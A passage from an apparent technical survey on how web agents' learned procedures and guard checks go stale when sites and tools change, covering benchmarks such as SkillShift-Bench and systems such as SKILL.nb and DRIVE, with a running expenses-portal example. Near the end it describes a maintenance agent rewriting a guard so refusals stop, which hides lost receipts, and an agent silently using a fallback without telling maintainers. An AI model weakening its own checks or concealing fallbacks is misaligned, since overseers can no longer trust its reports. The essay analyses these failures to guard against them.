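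An agent can't look up such changes in the public MCP registry, which doesn't record tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the descriptions, software packages and network addresses that the registry does record for 8,900 servers with more than one version. Some of this information had changed for 51.1% of the servers, and 40.6% had a silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same while a description or an address changed. A silent change can be just a rewritten description, so the 40.6% is not the share of servers whose tools behaved differently.

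Even an agent with no outdated memories does worse after its tools change. Liu, Hu and colleagues had a language model edit the tools on 123 servers to imitate real updates. Performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although both models could read the new definitions. New and modified tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference.

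### The same task on a changed website

To measure how drift affects learned procedures, researchers have to change the website without changing the task. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, did this with 355 tasks on three systems that they hosted themselves: GitLab for software projects, Magento for online shops and WordPress for websites. The request, the data it concerned, the functions it needed and the criteria for success all stayed the same. The researchers made three kinds of change:

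- Context: they replaced the site with a redesigned one. GitLab went from version 12.0.0 to 16.0.6, Magento from 1.9.3 to 2.4.6, and WordPress got a new theme. Menus, routes and controls moved.
- Appearance: a script altered fonts, spacing and button styles, and also removed or changed the IDs and class names that locators use.
- Execution: a dialog covered the whole screen and intercepted every click until the agent dismissed it. It appeared once per task.

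Agents using four methods and three language models learned procedures on the original sites, then attempted the tasks under all conditions. The pooled results cover both the original and redesigned sites.

| Condition | Success rate | Average steps | Skill calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added disturbance | 40.97% | 8.49 | 9.83% |
| Changed appearance | 35.23% | 9.38 | 16.70% |
| Blocking dialog | 18.69% | 11.99 | 27.60% |

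The first row doesn't show the effect of the redesign because half of its results come from the redesigned sites. Across the four methods, the average success rate was 46.4% on the original sites and 35.5% on the redesigned ones. The redesign lowered success by about 11 percentage points, nearly twice as much as the changed appearance did.

The dialog did the most damage, but it is the easiest of the three for a guard to handle. The fallback from the expenses portal is "If something covers the button, close it and check again." In one recorded failure, the agent noticed that something was wrong and asked whether it could proceed, but never closed the dialog.

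The redesign also produced failures that were harder to notice. Chen and colleagues examined Magento tasks that an agent had solved before a change and failed after it. When the change was a different appearance or a dialog, 35 of 39 failed runs used up their step limit, usually while repeating an action that produced errors. After the redesign, only 6 of 13 did, and the others ended early, on the wrong page or with a wrong answer. In one task, the agent had to find the total of the last five completed orders. It had originally opened the order list and added up the payments in five steps. On the redesigned site, it reported an outdated figure in a single step.

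### How much of the drop comes from the skills?

The agents seldom used their learned skills, so most of the drop in success can't be due to skills that had stopped working. ASI, a method that stores procedures as programs, averaged 0.16 skill calls per task. On the redesigned sites, a blocking dialog cut its success rate by 26 points, from 41.84% to 15.79%. With the dialog present, ASI made only about five skill calls per hundred tasks, so bad calls could explain at most about 5 of those points. The rest must come from the agent's ordinary clicking and reading.

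The failure shares in the table give each method equal weight, although SkillWeaver made more than 80% of the calls and had few failures. Weighting the methods by their number of calls gives much lower shares of roughly 3%, 6% and 11%, which still increase in the same order. The fourth method, AWM, has no skill calls to count because it puts its workflows into the agent's prompt as text.

### Checking each action against the current page

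Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't change the skill library. At each step, the agent proposes up to two actions, which can be learned skills or ordinary clicks. A *reranker* scores whether each can be carried out on the current page, then uses a language model to choose between them. On the redesigned portal, the agent might propose "click the element with the ID `attach`" and "click the button labeled Add receipt". If the page has no element with that ID, the reranker chooses the second.

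This kind of guard needs no memory of past failures because it checks only whether an action is possible now. The reranker raised average success from 37.90% to 41.26% with ASI's library frozen. A control that kept the rest of the system but skipped the reranking suggests that the choice between actions produced the gain.

The reranker's gain was 6.6 points when a dialog blocked the original sites but only 0.5 points on the redesigned sites with no other disturbance. The smaller gain is disappointing because a redesign is the most ordinary form of drift. It is probably small because the reranker tests whether an action is possible, and after a redesign the agent often takes an action that is possible but wrong. On the portal, for example, "submit" is still clickable when it only opens a confirmation page. The reranker also can't choose an action that the agent hasn't proposed.

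The paper's theoretical analysis concerns how much an agent can learn while its surroundings keep changing. It considers an idealized agent that estimates the results of its actions from recent runs only. Let K be the number of runs and V the total change in the environment over those runs. If the agent keeps the best number of recent runs, its total shortfall against the ideal policy for each run grows no faster than about

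K^(2/3) × (V + 1)^(1/3),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Dividing by K gives a shortfall per run proportional to the cube root of (V + 1)/K. If the portal changes once and then stays the same, the agent needs eight times as many runs to halve this limit. If the portal keeps changing at a steady pace, V grows along with K and the limit stops shrinking. Picking the best number of runs also requires knowing V in advance. The reranker does not perform this calculation, but the analysis guided its design.

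### When the requirements change

A procedure can also become outdated because people want something different. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (Cao, 2026) studied a written shopping procedure that finds the cheapest item in each category and adds up the prices. The procedure gives the wrong total if the customer wants several of each item, and it can miss a discount on a particular pair of items.

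Cao defined in advance which wrong answers would suggest that the agent was following the outdated procedure. In one task, the cheapest almonds and the cheapest rice crackers cost $4 each, but another pair cost $6 each with $5 off the total. An agent that followed the procedure would pay $8 instead of $7. Cao ran eight such tasks with the original procedure, a paraphrase, a version adapted to tables, and no procedure at all. None of the 32 runs produced a predefined error.

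This is encouraging but weak evidence. Cao used one small model, Qwen3-8B, ran each combination once, and put all the necessary facts in a short prompt. At most 18 of the 32 runs included a procedure and could have revealed a predefined error. Even if those runs were independent, the true error rate could be about 15%. In an earlier pilot, the model found the $20 solution to one task without a procedure, but with either of two procedures it chose overpriced almonds and paid $36.80. Follow-up tests didn't reveal a recurring pattern that would explain the difference.

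The result also depends on the procedure being text. A model that reads "add up the lowest prices" next to a discount offer can depart from the instruction, but a script would still add up the lowest prices, and a guard written in code would keep applying its old condition.

### Which predicates age fastest?

These studies measured tests, tools and procedures rather than guards, so any ranking of guards by how soon they become wrong is an inference. The evidence is strongest for predicates that depend on an element's position or internal name, such as "the third button is enabled" or "the element with the ID `attach` is visible". Locators caused nearly three quarters of the breakages in Hammoudi's study. In the second round of tests on live websites, incidental page changes and fragile locators together caused 74 of 98 failures.

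Predicates about the local setup also go out of date quickly. *From Registry to Repository* (2026), a study of how people write and maintain agent skills, found that the parts that reflected the local development context were the most likely to change, and it advises users to recheck file paths and version numbers periodically. A predicate that contains a date can go out of date even if the site doesn't change. For example, "The claim is dated March" may be a sensible test for an open accounting period only until the end of March. Test data that was too specific, including fixed dates, contributed to 42 of the 120 original failures on live sites.

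Predicates about the order of steps probably last longer, although a new confirmation page can make them wrong in a day. The most durable ones describe what the task requires, such as "the portal has received the whole receipt". Cao's history of one shopping program gives some support for this. As the site went through six versions, the code for reading pages and operating controls needed changes at the third, fourth and fifth, while the records show no change to the written procedure. This evidence is only suggestive, because people made those repairs and the program never used the procedure.

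Predicates that go out of date fastest are often the easiest to catch, because a missing page element can raise an error. More durable predicates may become wrong without any sign, for example when a valid call starts creating private repositories instead of public ones. It helps to store a guard's condition, such as "the portal has received the whole receipt", separately from the instructions for checking it on the current page, because only the instructions should need to change after most redesigns.

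## How can a stale guard be found and repaired?

When a stale guard lets a bad claim through, the accounts department may send the claim back or a postcondition check may catch it, and the agent can learn from the failure. When a stale guard rejects a good claim, the agent never runs the procedure from that state, so it gets no evidence that the guard was wrong.

The fallback hides the mistake even better. Before the portal's owner fixed the banner, the record of a typical refusal showed that the banner was present, the guard refused, and the agent closed the banner and submitted the claim. After the fix, the record is identical, so anyone who studied it would think the guard was still preventing failures.

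Ordinary runs show when a guard has missed a failure and should be stricter, but they almost never show when it has raised a false alarm and should be looser. An agent that updates its guards only from ordinary runs will therefore tend to add conditions and rarely remove any.

### Letting some refused runs go ahead

The most direct remedy is to ignore the guard in a random sample of the cases where it blocks a step, as long as a failure would be easy to undo. Attaching a receipt qualifies because nothing reaches the accounts department until step 4. The agent can click "attach" with the banner still up and check whether the file appears in the list. If it doesn't, the agent can close the banner and try again.

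Suppose the agent does this for one refusal in three. The banner still appears in nine of every forty claims, so forty claims provide about three trials. Under the old failure rate of 8 in 9, all three would succeed only once in 729 times, so three successes are strong evidence that something has changed. The old rate came from just nine runs, but even if the true failure rate had been 70%, all three would succeed only 2.7% of the time. With one trial per ten refusals, the agent would need about 133 claims for three trials.

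If the guard is still correct, the three trials waste a few clicks. The same experiment on "submit" would send the accounts department two or three bad claims for every forty filed, and each would take an hour of work.

The agent has to sample refusals at random. If it tries only the ones that look harmless, it will overestimate how often the guard is wrong.

A partial fix takes longer to detect. Suppose the banner now blocks clicks only in some browsers, and 12 of 15 trials succeed across 200 claims. An estimated 80% of refusals are false alarms, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 93%, so between about 7% and 45% of refusals are correct. That range includes 29%, the break-even share in the earlier net-gain example, so the agent should keep the guard and continue sampling.

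### Test copies and expiry dates

If a step is hard to undo, the agent can run the blocked procedure in a test copy of the portal. The copy has to receive the same updates as the real portal, or the test will keep confirming a guard that is already out of date.

A test copy is also the best place to examine a guard that never triggers. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* reports that the history of one real software agent contained checks that had once been relevant but no longer triggered. On the portal, the banner guard might stop triggering because the banner is gone, or because the banner was renamed in the page's code and the script can't find it. To find out which, the agent can put the current banner on the form in the test copy and repair the guard if it doesn't trigger.

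Expiry dates help when nobody knows that anything has changed. The earlier estimate for single steps on live websites was that about 16% break in six months. If guards break at the same rate, about 5% will be stale after a little under two months, so that would be a reasonable time for a guard to expire.

Some programmers already do something similar. Osmani (2026), in *Audit your Agent files*, describes official guidance to delete a coding agent's instructions, skills and hooks every couple of months and rebuild only what matters. He instead runs an automatic review every few weeks, in which each instruction must "earn its place again". But deleting a guard to see whether it is still needed is an experiment on real tasks. An expired guard should instead be tested in a trial or reviewed by a person, and if it protects an irreversible step, it should keep blocking that step in the meantime.

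A version change can trigger a review sooner than a fixed schedule would. TanStack's *CLI Reference* describes a toolkit that compares the software versions recorded with a skill against the current ones and flags any that differ. The documentation warns that a new version doesn't prove the guidance wrong, and tells maintainers to check what changed in the source before they edit anything. If the expenses portal doesn't publish a version number, the agent could save an outline of the form and later compare it with the current form.

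### Replaying checks that used to pass

Most changes to a page don't affect a given guard. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing monitors for observing values without considering the role each value plays in the skill. If the attach button gets a new color and a new ID, only the new ID affects a guard that finds the button by its ID.

Soatto (2026), in *When Agent Skills Go Stale*, turns this idea into a repair method called selective maintenance. It works in four stages:

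1. Replay the checks from earlier successful runs in the current environment, with no extra calls to a language model.
2. Determine whether any difference conflicts with something the skill relies on.
3. Repair only the affected content, and validate the result.
4. Rebuild the skill if a local repair isn't enough.

The system can find a stale guard without being told what changed. On the portal, for example, an old successful run might supply the check "the receipt's full file name is in the list". After the redesign shortens long names, that check fails on a draft that does have its receipt. The failure shows the agent which comparison to fix.

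Soatto compared skills before and after environment changes in four task settings with two models. Skills that had helped before a change could afterward lower performance by more than 10 percentage points compared with having no skill, or raise the cost of a run by nearly 40%. Sometimes the success rate stayed the same and only the savings shrank, so a monitor that tracks only success would miss the change.

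Selective maintenance raised accuracy by up to 67 percentage points and cut steps by up to 37%, compared with agents that kept using the stale skill. A 67-point gain is possible only if the agent's accuracy with the stale skill was 33% or lower, and that agent might also do much better by dropping the skill. The experiment is still good evidence that a system can find and fix outdated details without being told what changed.

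The agent still needs a trial to discover that an old obstacle has become harmless. Replaying checks from successful runs won't show this, because most of those runs had no banner. A banner on today's page so looks like a difference that matters, just as it did before the fix.

### From code to written procedure to bare intent

Maintenance takes time, and the agent may have claims to file on the Monday after the redesign. *SKILL.nb*, a system from ServiceNow Research and the Mila institute, is designed to keep working in the meantime. It stores each workflow as a notebook, a file that combines text, runnable code and the code's saved output. Every step has a short statement of intent, a written procedure, sometimes code, and two *gates*, a guard and a postcondition check. Both gates are ordinary code that tests things like the page's address, visible text and form values.

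For step 3 on the portal, the three versions might be:

- Code: click the element with the ID `attach` and upload the file.
- Procedure: click the button for adding a receipt, choose the file, and wait until its name appears.
- Intent: attach the receipt to the claim.

The agent checks the guard. If it fails and drift seems to be the reason, the agent tries a local repair, and if that doesn't work, the step fails. Otherwise the agent runs the code and checks the postcondition. If that check fails, it follows the procedure, and then works from the intent alone. Once a quarter of the steps in a run have failed or needed repair, it replans the rest of the task. These improvised repairs leave the stored workflow unchanged and go to separate maintenance agents, which test them before releasing a new version.

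This descent suits a step like attaching a file. It would be risky for "submit", because the code might file the claim and then fail a stale postcondition check. The agent would then file a duplicate unless it first looked for the existing claim.

The system's developers tested it on 258 hard web tasks, removing one main part at a time. A regression here is a task that worked before an update to the stored workflows and failed after it.

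| Version | Success rate | Regressions after updates |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 38.4% | 3.3% |
| No gates | 32.6% | 18.6% |
| No code | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| No fallback from code to text | 31.0% | 14.7% |
| No demotion or retirement | 34.1% | 12.4% |

The 5.8-point drop in success without gates could be due to chance, since a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to 14 points. The increase in regressions is much larger and makes sense, because without gates there are fewer checks to keep a bad update out of the library. The experiment removed both gates together, so it can't separate the effect of the guards from that of the postcondition checks.

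### Promotion, demotion and retirement

*SKILL.nb* uses four thresholds to decide when a workflow or step should change status.

| Decision | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Number of similar past runs | The workflow becomes available for reuse |
| Formalize | Number of validated runs that support a step | The step gets code |
| Demote | Number of accepted repairs to the step | The step goes back to written instructions |
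| Retire | Repair burden of the whole workflow | The workflow leaves the active library |

To calculate the repair burden, the system adds up the tokens used for accepted repairs to each step and divides each total by the number of tokens used in the largest single repair in its calibration records. It caps each result at 1 and averages over the steps. Suppose the largest repair used 50,000 tokens, and accepted repairs to the expenses procedure have used 80,000 on step 3, 10,000 on step 2 and none on the other two steps. Step 3 scores 1, step 2 scores 0.2 and the others score 0, so the burden is 0.30. The system would retire the procedure at a threshold of 0.25 but keep it at 0.50.

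The cap prevents one troublesome step from causing a long workflow to be rejected. But the paper acknowledges that tokens are a poor measure of importance. Fixing a guard's locator every week might use few tokens, even if each failure had sent a claim to the wrong place.

In a three-round test, the system promoted too much when it used permissive fixed thresholds. Success fell from 32.0% to 27.1%, and regressions rose to 22.0%. Strict fixed thresholds kept success near 31%. When the system calibrated thresholds separately for groups of similar workflows or steps, success reached 38.3%, with 3.3% regressions.

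None of the four thresholds applies to a guard by itself. A stale guard can distort them, because each false alarm may trigger an unnecessary repair to the step, and enough accepted repairs will demote code that still works.

### How many clean cases are enough?

To calibrate a threshold, the system replays past decisions and counts the harmful changes that the threshold would have let through. A small group of cases may contain no harmful changes just by luck, so the system uses an upper limit called the *Wilson bound*. With k harmful changes in n cases and p = k/n, the limit is

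[p + z²/(2n) + z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If k is zero, this shrinks to z²/(n + z²), or about 2.71/(n + 2.71).

| Cases | Limit with no harmful changes | Limit with one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.9% | 19.6% |
| 52 | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 4.4% |

The experiments allowed at most 5%, so a threshold needs 52 clean cases to qualify, or 87 cases if one of them has a harmful change. The rule of three would require 60 clean cases. An agent could apply the same test to a repaired guard. If the guard raises no false alarm on the 28 successful claims, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is still 8.8%, which is above 5%.

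Because of this requirement, a group with 1 to 51 cases can't meet the 5% limit, so it gets no automatic threshold and its changes go to review. This is cautious, and probably right for a guard with a short record. The paper's description obscures this result by presenting small groups as borrowing most of their threshold from the pooled data.

The 5% limit is also weaker than it seems, because the system divides the harmful changes by all logged cases in the group, including those the threshold would have held back. If a threshold admits 10 changes out of 100 and one of the 10 does harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 4.4%, so the threshold qualifies even though a tenth of the changes it admits are harmful. For a guard, it would be better to count false alarms among good runs and missed failures among bad ones, each with its own limit.

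The developers describe the bound as a filter based on past cases, not a guarantee. The system picks the best-scoring threshold after trying many, which makes it more likely that the chosen one did well by chance. The next redesign also may not resemble any earlier one.

### From GitLab 15 to GitLab 18

The same paper includes a test with real drift, in which a GitLab site was upgraded from version 15.7 to 18.9 with the official procedure, keeping the data for 180 tasks. A project's history, for example, was reached through a link labeled with the number of commits in 15.7 and through a button labeled "History" in 18.9. Each method was run on the tasks twice in the new version, once with an empty memory that it filled as it went, and once with a frozen copy of what it had learned on the old version.

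| Method | Solved when learning afresh | Solved with frozen memory |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 110 | 111 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 | 70 |
| AWM | 88 | 62 |

AWM is the workflow memory from SkillShift-Bench, and ReasoningBank stores reasoning strategies as text. Both did much worse with old memories than with none, and judging by their logs, the memories seem to have held outdated details such as button identifiers. The notebooks did no measurable harm but gave no measurable head start, since an agent with workflows for all 180 tasks solved only one more task than an agent that started with nothing.

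*SKILL.nb* attributes the result to its gates and fallbacks, which is plausible but untested, because the migration appendix compares only complete methods and includes no version without gates. The written procedures and intents may have been enough on their own, since they describe the task with fewer details of the page. The upgrade test also froze the stored workflows, so it shows how the system copes with drift before maintenance but provides no evidence about demotion or retirement afterwards. *SKILL.nb* says that its benchmarks examined the library's growth more thoroughly than its correction.

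### Patching one locator at a time

*DRIVE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repairs web skills at a smaller scale. Each operation in a skill has an ordered list of locators, which are ways to find its target, such as an internal ID, the visible text or a nearby label. The agent uses the first one that matches. If a locator fails, the system moves it down the list or deletes it, and it adds working locators found in later runs. It can also add a small fallback, such as closing a dialog. The system removes a skill from the library if it keeps failing after repeated patches.

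A guard could also keep a list like this, but the first match may be the wrong element. A locator that looks for any button near the word "receipt" might find "delete receipt". Althoubi's experiments showed the same danger with edits that accept the closest match. A safer guard would require two locators to agree and give no verdict if they don't.

The system counts a skill as failing only if the agent has retrieved and run it. Each skill's description of the pages and tasks it suits works much like a guard on the whole procedure. If the portal moves to a new address and the description no longer matches, the agent stops using the skill, so the system records no failure and doesn't patch it. This is the missing-feedback problem again, and occasionally trying skills whose descriptions don't match would help here too.

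Patches also depend on a correct diagnosis. A language model sorts failures into reasoning errors, which lead to written advice, and interaction errors, which lead to repaired code. It agreed with human reviewers on 69.1% of 81 failures. It mistook 14 of 34 interaction errors for reasoning errors, often after an unexpected pop-up had led the agent to try strange alternatives. If a claim failed because of the banner, the failure could easily lead to advice to think more carefully instead of a code repair.

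The agent succeeded on 52.8% of tasks with its full skill library and 45.5% without skills. The test sites didn't change during the test, so this gain doesn't measure how well the patches handle drift.

### Tiers based on use

In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) rank whole skills by past performance rather than repairing their locators. A robot practices tasks it sets itself and saves working code as skills. Each new skill starts as "experimental". If it succeeds repeatedly, it becomes "verified" and the planner prefers it; if it fails repeatedly, it becomes "deprecated" and is hidden from the planner.

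Tiers are simple to add to a guard library. An experimental guard could issue warnings, and only a verified guard could block a step. That would limit the harm from a guard based on three or four traces. But a deprecated skill can't be reinstated if nobody runs it, and a verified guard keeps its status if nobody tests its refusals. Zhang and colleagues report large gains from practice, but they froze the library before measuring those gains, so the value of the tiers remains unknown.

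Lifetime counts also react slowly to drift. If a guard gave 100 correct verdicts before the redesign and five wrong ones after it, its lifetime record is still 95% correct. *OpenKAGE* (2026) keeps two counts for each skill, one to show whether the latest fix worked and the other to show whether the skill deserves trust at all. A guard needs both, and the first should restart after every repair and every known change to the site.

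### Repair, relearn or delete

The right response depends on which part has become outdated, which a trial can usually show.

| Result of the trial | Response |
|---|---|
| The receipt is attached, but the guard can't find its name | Repair the check and keep the condition |
| The banner is up, and repeated attempts succeed anyway | Delete the guard, but keep the old version |
| The guard passes, and the claim fails for a new reason | Keep the guard and learn another |
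| Most steps and guards fail on the new pages | Relearn the procedure and its guards together |

Repair should come first when the condition still matters, because a small change puts less of what already works at risk. In the simulated world of *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution* (2026), an agent that repaired only the faulty part of a program solved every test request that combined familiar goals. When it replaced whole programs instead, success fell to 9.5%, and in 41.8% of cases the final replacement had broken something that worked before. Real websites are messier, but an agent could make the same mistake on the portal by rewriting all four guards because one of them misread a file name.

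Relearning makes sense when a redesign has changed the order of the steps, or when repairs take longer than new runs would. The agent can still test the new guards against the old failures, after checking that each cause of failure still exists.

It is easy to delete the wrong guard because an unneeded guard and a broken one can look alike. *Beyond Gain* (2026) describes the same problem with skills. When a skill doesn't change the success rate, the model may have learned to do the task without it, or the task may fail either way. Only the first is a reason to retire the skill, so the paper bases the decision on how well the model does without it. Retiring skills by this rule caused no detectable drop in performance on SkillsBench.

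The same test works for a guard. If claims succeed at the same high rate with the guard on or off, the agent can delete it. If they often fail either way, the guard may be checking for the wrong condition, and deleting it would not fix the cause. The result can differ between models, since a stronger one may close the banner without a reminder.

Keeping everything is risky. Zhang, Cui and colleagues find in *Library Drift* that when a skill library grows and no skills are removed based on their results, it retrieves worse skills and stops improving. Unneeded guards also raise false alarms.

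### Repairs that hide a fault

An agent that repairs a guard automatically is guessing that the guard is wrong and the portal is fine. Suppose that after the redesign, the server starts to discard receipts larger than 10 megabytes, but the page still displays "upload complete". The guard for step 4 can't find the file name in the list, so it correctly refuses. A maintenance agent that knows about the redesign may wrongly attribute the refusals to drift and rewrite the guard to look for "upload complete". The refusals then stop, and claims with oversized receipts go in without them.

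This repair looks successful to the agent because the guard passes, the procedure finishes, and the portal displays a claim number. Only a check from another source, such as downloading the receipt from the submitted claim, would expose the mistake. Repairs in SKILL.nb have a similar weakness. They must pass the step's gates and a broader validation, but the maintenance agents can change the gates in the same update, and passing a gate that was just rewritten is weak evidence that the repair works.

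Repeatedly editing a skill without seeing its results can make it much worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), thirty rounds of such editing lowered the success rate on SkillsBench from 39.9% to 26.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna and from 52.9% to 40.2% for GPT-6.1-Sol. The edited skills did worse than the originals in all 20 full evaluations. Knowing what changed doesn't solve the problem either, since *Repo2Skill-Evo* reports that even frontier agents struggle to update skills reliably from a project's official patches.

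*Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) proposes a benchmark that judges an update by whether the disrupted tasks recover, whether unaffected tasks still succeed, and whether errors from one edit carry over into later ones. The second test matters most for the rewritten portal guard. The new guard must refuse both the original half-uploaded receipt, which the agent has in a trace, and a discarded receipt, which the agent can plant in a test copy. If the guard accepts either, the maintenance agent has removed its protection along with the mistaken refusals.

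Loosening a guard on an irreversible step should also require a person's approval, because the evidence for a false alarm is often indirect. Such a guard can usually be tightened automatically and tested later in the sampled trials.

Even a correct repair can hide a fault. If the agent closes the banner on nine claims out of forty and tells nobody, its success rate looks fine while employees who file claims by hand keep losing their receipts. Sending the portal's maintainers a log of how often each fallback runs would give them a reason to fix the banner.
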